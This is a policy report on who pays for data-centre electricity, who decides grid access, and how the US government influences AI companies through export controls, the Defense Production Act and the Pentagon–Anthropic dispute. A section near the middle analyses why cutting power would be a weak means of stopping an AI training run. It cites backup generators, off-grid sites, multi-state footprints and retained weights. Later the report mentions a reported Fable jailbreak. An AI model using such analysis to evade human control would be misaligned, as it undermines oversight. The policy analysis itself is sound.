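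### When a large customer lowers everyone's rates

A utility has to maintain its lines and plants no matter how much electricity people use, so much of its cost is fixed. A new customer who helps pay those fixed costs can make electricity cheaper for everyone else.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion and sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year, so its customers pay $100 per megawatt-hour towards those costs. A data centre then connects and pays $150 million a year towards them. If the utility has spare capacity and spends only $50 million a year on new equipment, its other customers have to cover $900 million, or $90 per megawatt-hour. If the utility has to spend $250 million a year on new plants and lines, they have to cover $1.1 billion, or $110 per megawatt-hour. In general, the other customers' rates fall if the data centre pays more than it adds to the utility's costs.

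The Brattle Group, an economic consultancy, and the Energy Systems Integration Group modelled one very large electricity customer in dozens of situations across four American power markets. The customer lowered other people's rates by about 6% in the best case and raised them by about 9% in the worst, according to Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*. The outcome depended mostly on whether the grid had spare capacity, whether the customer used as much power as it had promised, and how much it was required to pay.

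Evidence from the states is also mixed. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Brattle found that actual prices from 2019 to 2024 tended to rise less in states where electricity use grew faster. North Dakota's use grew by nearly 40%, partly because of data centres, and its inflation-adjusted prices fell. Maryland, the main example on the other side, has rising bills and few data centres of its own.

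The two findings are compatible, because the Berkeley study ends before PJM's high capacity prices reached customers. Many grids still had spare capacity during the study period, so new customers could share the cost of existing equipment. PJM has now fallen short of its target in two consecutive auctions, so it no longer meets the first of Brattle's conditions. Data centres may well keep lowering rates where there is spare generating capacity, but I see little reason to expect this in PJM until it has more supply.

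### State tariffs and laws

A large-load tariff is a set of prices and contract terms for very big customers. It mainly protects other ratepayers when a customer uses less power than it asked for. In November 2025 Virginia's utility regulator approved one for Dominion customers of 25 megawatts or more, starting in January 2027. These customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and at least 60% of the generating capacity. A data centre that reserved 100 megawatts but used only 40 would still pay for 85 megawatts of wires and 60 megawatts of generation.

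Such a tariff legally binds both the utility and its customers. It also discourages developers from reserving power for projects they may never build. But 85% is less than the whole cost, and Virginia's regulator has no power over what Maryland's suppliers pay in PJM's auction. Even so, Maryland should benefit too if the tariff makes Virginia's demand forecasts more realistic.

Florida, Tennessee and Oklahoma also passed laws with the same aim in May 2026, according to Clean Energy Group (2026). Utah had already required large customers to pay the added cost of serving them, McWard (2026) told Vermont's legislature in *Data Centers Electricity Payments*.

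These laws differ in how much they require. Florida's lists the costs that data centres must cover, while Alabama's standard is vague enough that MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, expects disputes over it. Nebraska's merely allows its public utilities to negotiate rates with data centres.

### The pledge and two bills that stalled

In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the Trump administration had promoted. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* page, hyperscalers will pay for the power generation, delivery and grid upgrades they need. More than 300 organisations have since joined, including utilities and state governors.

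The pledge is voluntary and, according to TechRadar's *Families, farmers and small businesses should not be forced*, gave little detail on what the companies would pay for. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, argue that states have to turn it into enforceable rules. A company that breaks the pledge risks bad publicity, which probably matters to Google or Amazon but much less to a small, little-known developer.

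Congress then considered two bills that would have put similar promises into law. The Ratepayer Protection Act proposed a standard requiring data centres of 100 megawatts or more to pay the full added cost of any power plants and lines they needed, even if they left early, and to give the utility financial security before it started building. But states would only have had to consider the standard within two years, and could then have rejected it, according to POWER's *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*.

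The House passed the bill 417 to 3 in September, but it got 57 votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 to advance (Boudreaux, 2026, *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans from data center*). The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill a "fraud" because it was voluntary. He preferred Senator Martin Heinrich's GRID Savings Act, which would have required customers of 150 megawatts or more to pay for the upgrades needed to connect them. Financial Express' *Who pays for AI* reports that Heinrich's bill would also have given FERC clearer authority over those connections.

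Schumer had a point, since many states were already writing such rules without being told to consider them. The near-unanimous House vote also suggests that the bill required little of anyone.

### The law of December 2026

Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3. Congress instead passed a larger energy bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Heinrich wrote it with three other senators, and it mainly speeds up permits for power plants and lines. After Democrats won both houses in November's election, some wanted to wait for the new Congress and negotiate a better deal. But the Senate passed the bill that month by 62 to 33, and the House followed on December 1 by 249 to 176.

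Section 2107 of the law deals with data centres' electricity costs, with one rule for the prices that states regulate and another for interstate transmission.

Under the first rule, a utility may not pass the added cost of serving a data centre on to other customers. This cost includes new generation and storage as well as wires, and the data centre still owes it after ending its power purchases early. States may charge data centres more than the added cost and use the difference to lower other customers' bills. To find the added cost, regulators have to estimate what the utility would have avoided spending if it had never agreed to serve the site. PJ Media's *Trump Signed the Permitting Law* (2026), an opinion column, predicts that most disputes will be about that calculation. For example, if a utility replaces a worn-out transformer with a larger one, someone has to decide how much of the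 price is due to the data centre.

According to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), the September draft applied this rule only to sites of 20 megawatts or more that connected after the law took effect. The draft did not change contracts that regulators had already approved.

The second rule requires FERC to change its 1994 transmission pricing policy, which generally lets a utility charge a customer for either its share of the existing network or the new lines it needs, whichever costs more. Data centres will now pay for both. If a site's share of the network is $20 million a year and its new lines cost $15 million, its charge rises from $20 million to $35 million, and the utility must use the extra $15 million to lower what it collects from other customers.

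Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* that data centres would pay $55 billion for transmission under an earlier version of the bill, $35 billion more than under current policy. The estimate may change once FERC decides what counts as an added cost. FERC has until early March 2027 to revise the policy and propose a rule, and then up to a year to finalise it, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners*. Data centres that let the grid operator interrupt their service will get a lower rate.

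| Measure | Who must pay more | How binding it is | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's tariff | Dominion customers of 25 MW or more | Binding | Starts in January 2027 |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Companies that signed | Voluntary | In effect |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | New data centres of 100 MW or more | States could reject it | Stalled in the Senate |
| GRID Savings Act | Customers of 150 MW or more | Mandatory | Not passed |
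| Section 2107 of the new law | Data centres that need added plants or wires | Mandatory | Signed; FERC still has to write its rules |

### The auction price

The new law does much less about PJM's auction price. In the example with 100 megawatts of old demand, the data centre paid for all the capacity it needed, so it could pass the law's test even though everyone else's bill doubled. A regulator could perhaps argue that the higher price is an added cost of serving the data centre. But one site usually has little effect on the price, even if hundreds together have a large one. The rule also concerns the utility that serves the data centre, so a Maryland household could hardly use it to recover costs that came from Virginia.

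PJM has started to deal with the problem more directly. It plans to make up its shortfall of 6,831 megawatts by buying capacity separately under 15-year contracts. Under its original proposal, this could have cost households served by one Maryland utility, Potomac Edison, as much as $10.63 a month, but those served by another, BGE, only 39 cents. These estimates from the state's ratepayer advocate assume that households would pay the entire cost. In October PJM proposed dividing the cost according to how much demand from large users grows, which should put more of it on the areas where data centres are being added. FERC has not yet approved this version.

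Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the Energy Department wants PJM to track whether each project opens, shrinks or is cancelled, so that the right customers pay for new plants. Bowring's proposal for a separate auction would go further, because data centres would bid against each other for new capacity and no longer raise the price of capacity for everyone else.

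PJM plans to hold its next regular auction in December 2026. On November 30, Ohio's official consumer advocate and other groups asked FERC to postpone it because data centres could raise bills again (Monterose, 2026, *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns*). Some Democrats want a stricter law next year. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio has proposed letting FERC approve the rates that certain utilities charge data centres above 50 megawatts, and says companies that failed to cover their costs could face fines of up to $15 million a day (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*).

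## Who decides whether a data centre gets power

An American data centre needs permission from several public bodies and companies before it can draw power from the grid, and it can't avoid this by offering to pay more. In August 2026 the governor of Texas stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's grid, however much money they had. Grid operators can also require some large users to cut their demand in an emergency. But these powers exist to keep the grid running, and no regulator appears to have used them to control what an AI model does.

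### The decisions a project needs

The table lists the decisions in their usual order. Companies work on several at once, so the slowest one sets the opening date.

| Decision | Who makes it | Typical or planned time |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the land | City or county council | A few months to over a year |
| Electricity contract | The utility, on terms that a state commission approves | Several months |
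| Grid study and connection | Grid operator and utility | Nine months planned in Texas; about two years in PJM |
| New power plants for the grid | State authorities for the site; grid operator for the connection | Median wait of 55 months for a connection in 2023 |
| Air permit for a plant on site | State or local air agency | Often a year or more for a large plant |

A council usually decides after public hearings whether to rezone the land or grant a special permit, and it may set conditions on noise or water. Texas counties have no general zoning powers, so this step rarely applies in much of the state.

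The company then asks the local utility for service. Utilities generally have a duty to serve everyone in their territory, but that duty does not require them to supply a gigawatt by a particular date. The contract sets how much power the utility will deliver and when delivery starts.

In the grid study, engineers use a computer model of the network to test whether it could carry the new load even if a line or transformer failed. If not, they work out which upgrades it needs, and the company may have to wait for the utility to build them.

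A grid connection is of little use if the region has too few power plants. States decide where plants can be built, while FERC, the federal regulator, sets the terms on which they connect to the transmission network, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Co-Location Arrangements*. FERC has suspended PJM's purchase of extra capacity until at least February 2027, and the new plants need not be running until the year starting in June 2032, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026).

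### FERC's orders on large users

States regulate sales to final users such as data centres, so FERC had long left the connection of large users to states and utilities. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed it to write a national rule for users of 20 megawatts or more. On June 18, 2026 FERC instead gave the six regional grid operators under its authority 60 days to justify their rules for large users or suggest changes. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) explains that this was narrower than the broad rule interested parties had widely expected.

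Those orders changed no rules by themselves, and they do not apply to regions without such an operator, including much of the South-east. They do not apply to most of Texas either, because its grid has few links to other states. FERC has left Wright's request open, so a national rule could still follow.

All six operators have proposed new rules, which FERC has yet to approve. New England's operator would require large users to bring new power supply to get guaranteed service. The operator for the central states would offer one kind of service that it could cut to zero whenever the local price passes $25 per megawatt-hour, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

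PJM proposes to study new users and new power plants together in 12 months, half the time it takes now. It expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). The first projects would therefore get their results around the end of 2028.

PJM's proposal also includes three new kinds of service for users that agree to limit their demand. One starts before the utility has finished its upgrades, if the data centre agrees to cut its demand when the grid is short of power. Another suits a data centre beside a power plant. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives FERC's example of a 1,000-megawatt site that gets 900 megawatts from the plant and reserves only 100 from the grid, so PJM has to plan lines and generation for only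 100 megawatts. If the plant fails, the site must reduce its demand instead of drawing the missing 900 megawatts from the grid.

Customers on these services would have to show that they can cut their demand within five minutes. Holland & Knight report that PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after a first failure to comply and end it after a second. A suspension would last longer than the 90-day training run in the earlier example, so a developer would have a strong reason to comply.

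These customers accept power cuts in exchange for a faster or smaller connection. PJM also wanted to impose cuts on new large users that did not bring enough generation to match their demand. FERC rejected most of that plan on October 9, 2026, because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In an earlier case, FERC declined to rule that PJM could refuse users it could not supply reliably (RTO Insider).

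The states decide who loses power first. David Rosner, a FERC commissioner, thinks data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but says state regulators have to write that rule, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

### Texas's Senate Bill 6

Texas already has such a rule. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, sets conditions for new users of 75 megawatts or more on the ERCOT grid, which covers most of the state. It provides for two kinds of compulsory power cut.

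One Texas rule applies during "firm load shed", when ERCOT orders utilities to disconnect customers to keep the grid from collapsing. Section 39.170 of the Texas Utilities Code, *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2026), requires utilities to have a procedure for cutting off large users at such times, and to install any equipment they need for it before the user connects. According to the law firm Butler Snow, this covers non-critical users that connected at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, so data centres that connected earlier are exempt.

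The other kind of cut can come before any blackout. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves available through the market, it may direct a utility to make a large user "either deploy the customer's on-site backup generating facilities or curtail load", in the words of the Texas Legislature. A data centre with enough generators could comply and keep computing if it stayed within its emission limits.

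In both cases, ERCOT acts through the utility. Texas officials have recommended that the legislature clarify in 2027 whether regulators can let ERCOT give orders to data centres directly, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). The law also creates a voluntary scheme in which large users offer to reduce demand before an emergency.

Senate Bill 6 is in force, but the state's Public Utility Commission has until December 31, 2026 to finish the detailed rules, including the definition of an emergency for the second kind of cut. By August it had completed two of the five sets of rules. In November its staff proposed a standard connection contract that would let ERCOT give a data centre's transmission capacity to another user in some circumstances. The proposal is open for comment until December 14.

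### The Texas freeze

The governor has delayed far more projects than Senate Bill 6 has. By summer 2026 companies had asked ERCOT to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand, over five times the Texas grid's record demand. ERCOT was about to study the more serious projects together, with results due in April 2027 and final allocations in June. To take part, a company had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a gigawatt, which is only about a thousandth of the cost of building and equipping the site.

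On August 3 Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection. ERCOT postponed its study and stopped giving data centres of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. In September Abbott also halted state permits, including air permits. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reported at the time that ERCOT expected to finish the audit by December.

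The state resumed issuing permits on November 16, but the halt to grid connections seems to have continued. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that, as of November 28, nobody had found a public notice lifting it. ERCOT's reports are due on December 10, and the commission plans to discuss them a week later. Another halt may follow. According to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January.

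The audit may still help serious developers by removing speculative projects from the queue. In September ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier and excluded 373 others from the study. The top tier alone would add demand equal to almost three-quarters of the state's record, so many of those projects will probably have to wait for new power plants and lines.

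### Power plants of their own

A company that generates all its own electricity can avoid the grid study, but it still needs a site, fuel and usually an air permit. xAI's first Memphis site began operating in 2024, powered largely by gas turbines. The company argued that temporary turbines did not need a permit in their first year. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, announced that it would sue over the pollution. xAI had trained and released its Grok 3 model by the time the county health department issued a permit in July, which covered 15 turbines totalling 247 megawatts.

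Few companies could count on the same leniency, and a late permit or a successful lawsuit could idle a plant after its owner has paid for it. Turbines and engines are also scarce.

Fuel can be another obstacle. To supply the one-gigawatt site with the $590 million annual electricity bill, gas generators with an efficiency of 40% would burn about 160 million cubic feet of gas a day, roughly as much as 900,000 average American homes use. A site of that size may need a new pipeline. FERC reviews proposals for interstate pipelines, so a company that avoids the grid may still have to wait for a decision from the same regulator.

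Most contracts for nuclear power leave a data centre dependent on the grid, because the reactor feeds the grid and the data centre draws power from it at another location. The contract can secure a price and help to pay for the reactor, but the local utility still controls the wires. Gayed (2026) reports in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* that an October 2026 deal between Google and Constellation, a large owner of reactors, is to add 890 megawatts of nuclear supply.

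In November 2024 FERC rejected an agreement that would have let Amazon take 480 megawatts directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, up from 300. The next year Amazon and Talen, the plant's main owner, agreed on up to 1,920 megawatts delivered through the grid instead.

Companies can also buy generators, or the firms that build them. Google's parent, Alphabet, agreed in December 2025 to pay $4.75 billion for Intersect, which develops power plants alongside data centres. In Texas, Chevron is backing a plant that will supply Microsoft without a grid connection (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

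Regulators restrict some of these arrangements because a plant that serves one data centre may no longer be available to other customers. In Texas, a new large user needs the commission's approval before it can offset its demand against a plant that was already on the grid in September 2025. PJM would, with some exemptions, let a customer subtract at most 50 megawatts of on-site generation when calculating how much grid service the customer needs. Both rules favour companies that build new plants over those that take the output of existing ones.

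### Federal help and local refusals

President Trump's Executive Order 14318, issued in July 2025, is meant to speed up the construction of large AI data centres and the power plants and lines that serve them. It directs federal agencies to shorten environmental reviews and offer federal land. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. A company building on federal land can largely avoid local zoning but still needs electricity, so OpenAI's campus in Ohio, which is partly on federal land, is to have its own gas plants. The order has less effect on other land because it cannot change state law, and states, councils and utilities make most of the decisions in the table.

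Local governments have become less welcoming. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other American county, voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, DCD reports. Such a pause does not close existing data centres.

A refusal may not stop a project either. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a planned campus called Project Blue. Annexation would have given the campus access to city water. The developer kept the site outside the city limits and changed the design to use much less water, and that December the state commission approved its electricity contract. Local opposition can delay a project and make it more expensive, but a company with several possible sites can usually go somewhere else.

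### Could a government control AI through its electricity?

Cutting off electricity looks like a convenient way for a government to stop a particular training run. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide, and a utility can disconnect it within minutes without the developer's help. Losing power could be serious for a developer that relied heavily on one site, as Anthropic did on New Carlisle at the end of 2025.

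A utility that disconnects a data centre cannot choose which work to stop, because research, training and inference often share a site, and so do different companies. Disconnecting Colossus 2 to stop SpaceXAI would also cut off Anthropic and Cursor. A developer that lost power would still have its checkpoints and model weights, and could continue on other chips if it had any.

A sudden disconnection can also disturb the grid. In July 2024 about 1,500 megawatts of data centres in Northern Virginia switched to backup power at almost the same moment, and grid operators had to reduce generation quickly. After another incident in July 2026, PJM, the regional grid operator, has proposed rules to keep large computing sites connected through brief disturbances. A planned shutdown over ten or twenty minutes would be safer, but it would need the help of the data centre's operator.

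Backup generators could keep a site running for hours or days after a disconnection. OpenAI's site in Shackelford County is off the grid, so no utility can disconnect it. To shut it down, a government would have to stop its gas supply or withdraw its air permit, and air permit law deals with pollution.

Large developers also use sites in several states, under different utilities and commissions. Texas regulators, for example, have no authority over the New Carlisle site in Indiana. A developer that lost one site could move its inference to another fairly easily. Moving a frontier training run would be harder because it needs many closely linked chips, so cutting off power would be most effective against a developer with only one site large enough for such a run.

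By law, utilities generally have to treat similar customers alike. FERC rejected even a plan to protect the grid from a shortage, partly for that reason. Texas's Senate Bill 6 allows compulsory cuts only when the state's grid is short of power.

The Federal Power Act gives the Energy Secretary emergency powers over electricity, but courts read them narrowly. In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down an order to keep a Michigan coal plant open because it found no emergency of the kind the law requires, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026). Although that case concerned a power plant rather than an electricity customer, an Energy Secretary who called a dangerous AI model an electricity emergency would probably lose in court for the same reason.

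Officials have more discretion when deciding whether to let a data centre connect to the grid than when using emergency powers. Texas Governor Greg Abbott's audit covers each project's ownership, public subsidies, electricity, water and effects on neighbours. Mondaq's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement For Data Center Projects* (2026) does not list what the computers will be used for among the audit's subjects.

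Abbott did not specify which answers would lead to a refusal. National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* warns that regulators could treat similar projects differently and that developers would not know why. Officials could misuse this discretion to delay a company whose models they disliked, though the company could challenge the decision as arbitrary.

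Texas may also start considering who owns a data centre. A state law keeps companies controlled from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia out of critical infrastructure, and one recommendation for 2027 would extend it to large computing sites. The state would then use grid access for national security, but it would select companies by their owners rather than by what their models do. Similarly, the electricity discounts in western China influence which chips a company buys.

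Governments have gone further with cryptocurrency mining, in which people earn digital coins by running computers that do huge numbers of calculations. In 2021 the Chinese province of Sichuan ordered power companies to cut off a group of miners. The next year New York placed a two-year ban on new air permits for fossil-fuel plants that power the most energy-intensive kind of mining on site. A legislature could pass a similar law for AI training.

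Such a law would be harder to enforce because an AI cluster can switch from training to answering users, whereas a mining machine can do little besides mine. Training causes sharper swings in electricity demand than answering users does, so a utility might notice a large training run. But companies already smooth out those swings to protect the grid, and a utility can't tell from the meter what the model is learning.

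## How governments control computing they do not own

Governments have more precise ways to influence AI companies than cutting off their electricity. They can license chip exports, demand a company's products in an emergency, exclude it from public contracts, test its models or take shares in it. The United States has used or threatened to use each of these since 2025. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest models worldwide within hours of a letter from the Commerce Department, even though the models ran on privately owned chips.

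### Why compute is easier to control than software

Sastry and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can regulate compute more easily than data, algorithms or finished models, which people can copy at almost no cost. They give four reasons. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. A chip is a physical object, so a government can stop someone from getting it. Officials can count chips and operations, which lets them write rules with clear thresholds. Finally, a few companies dominate the key steps in making the chips.

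With these advantages, a government might find out who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the compute for it, and stop those who break the rules. Finding out who is developing it is difficult, because a satellite image of a data centre does not show what the chips are doing. The small number of suppliers helps only the governments with authority over them, chiefly those of the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

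### Chip export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends a controlled product abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so TSMC in Taiwan needs American permission to make the most advanced AI chips for a Chinese customer.

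The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can restrict exports by publishing a rule for everyone or by sending one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Just Security. In April 2025 it used one to require a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. That summer the administration agreed to allow the sales again and asked for 15% of the revenue in return. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

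US export controls on AI chips depend on the destination. Nvidia cannot sell its best chips to China, but in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications to export the older H200 there case by case. For the Gulf, the department licenses a set number of chips for named companies such as G42. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip exports by country, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

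The controls have slowed China down, as Huawei's shortage of memory shows, but chips are still smuggled in, and Chinese companies can also rent them abroad. Even by Epoch AI's lowest estimate, the smuggled chips have nearly four times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to renting chips remotely. Export law had traditionally not covered this (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

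Enforcement has been uneven. S&P Global (2026) reports that by July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had added no company to its export blacklist for nine months, the longest gap since 2008. At the time, the bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

The US government cannot switch off chips once they are in a foreign data centre, but it can refuse to license the next shipment. That is a serious threat to a buyer like G42, which wants newer chips every year, but much less of a threat to a buyer that already has enough.

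### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president make a company accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. In March 2020, President Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. The government can also use the act to demand information from industry.

President Biden used the information powers for AI in October 2023. His order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, about the size of a recent frontier run, and owners to report very large computing clusters. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a permanent reporting rule.

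The government could probably also use a priority order to obtain computing power. If Nvidia had no chips to spare for the intelligence agencies, the president could try to have their order filled first. The agencies would still have to pay, so the act would not help if Congress refused to provide the money.

The government's power to use the Defense Production Act to change how a company's AI model behaves is less clear. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without certain restrictions. Senators Warren and Kim objected in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had meant the act for mobilising industry in emergencies. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so the courts have not had to decide. An order to deliver an existing model on different contract terms would be fairly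 close to the act's usual purpose. An order to retrain a model so that it no longer refused certain tasks would be harder to defend, because Anthropic would have to make a product it had never sold.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth made that threat in a dispute over how the military could use Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

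Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that current AI was too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department.

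Anthropic and the Pentagon were mainly arguing over a principle, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions and could not see directly how the military used Claude. If the Pentagon had broken the restrictions, Anthropic could at most have complained of a breach of contract.

#### The ban and the clouds

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to agree. At 3:47 pm that day, President Trump announced that every federal agency would stop using its products. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. He also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

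This last measure could have cut Anthropic off from most of its compute. Amazon and Google, which own most of the chips it uses, also sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, the ban would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of their largest customers. They did not have to choose. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked one version of the designation in March, and in April Google agreed to supply Anthropic with more chips.

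#### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the US military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
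| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for criticism | Anthropic could alter how Claude behaves, whatever its motives |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had no good reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its models. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

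A majority of the Washington court thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear losing functions it needed, because Anthropic trains Claude, can offer updates and builds in restrictions. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but they held that the law does not require a bad motive. They also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because the contract talks failed, not because Anthropic had criticised it.

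Almost any AI supplier could count as a risk under the majority's reasoning, since they all train their models and can update them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether the same reasoning could apply to a cloud company that threatens to cut off an agency over unpaid bills. The ruling seems to give the Pentagon wide discretion over which suppliers it excludes.

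The surviving designation is much narrower than Hegseth's original ban. Contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in their work for the government, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. They can still use Claude for other customers, and cloud companies can still rent chips to Anthropic. The appeals court's ruling does not bar Anthropic from civilian agencies, though Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described it as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

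On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

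#### The NSA keeps using the model

The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, kept using Anthropic's technology after the designation. In April, TechRadar's *US security agency still using Mythos despite ban* cited an Axios report that the agency was using Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* summarises a Financial Times report that by June Anthropic had about six engineers working inside the agency, which was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency lost access to the newer Mythos 5 later in June, after the White House imposed limits.

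The Pentagon had signed large AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia by May, so it could do without Anthropic's Claude for much of its work. The NSA apparently found Mythos harder to replace. Excluding Anthropic freed the Pentagon from terms it disliked, but Anthropic did not change the terms.

### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which offers Mythos's abilities to the public with added safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone.

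#### What the government feared

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found one in Fable that could help an attacker make a working cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

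The partner was reportedly Amazon, which also invests in Anthropic. If so, Amazon influenced Anthropic's product more by warning the government than it easily could have by renting Anthropic computing capacity. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Without the technical evidence, outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justified the order.

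#### Was it legal?

The order was an unprecedented use of export law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Commerce sent it as an "is informed" letter and cited a rule on military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. But the order applied to all foreign nationals, and Commerce did not explain in the letter how the models would help military intelligence.

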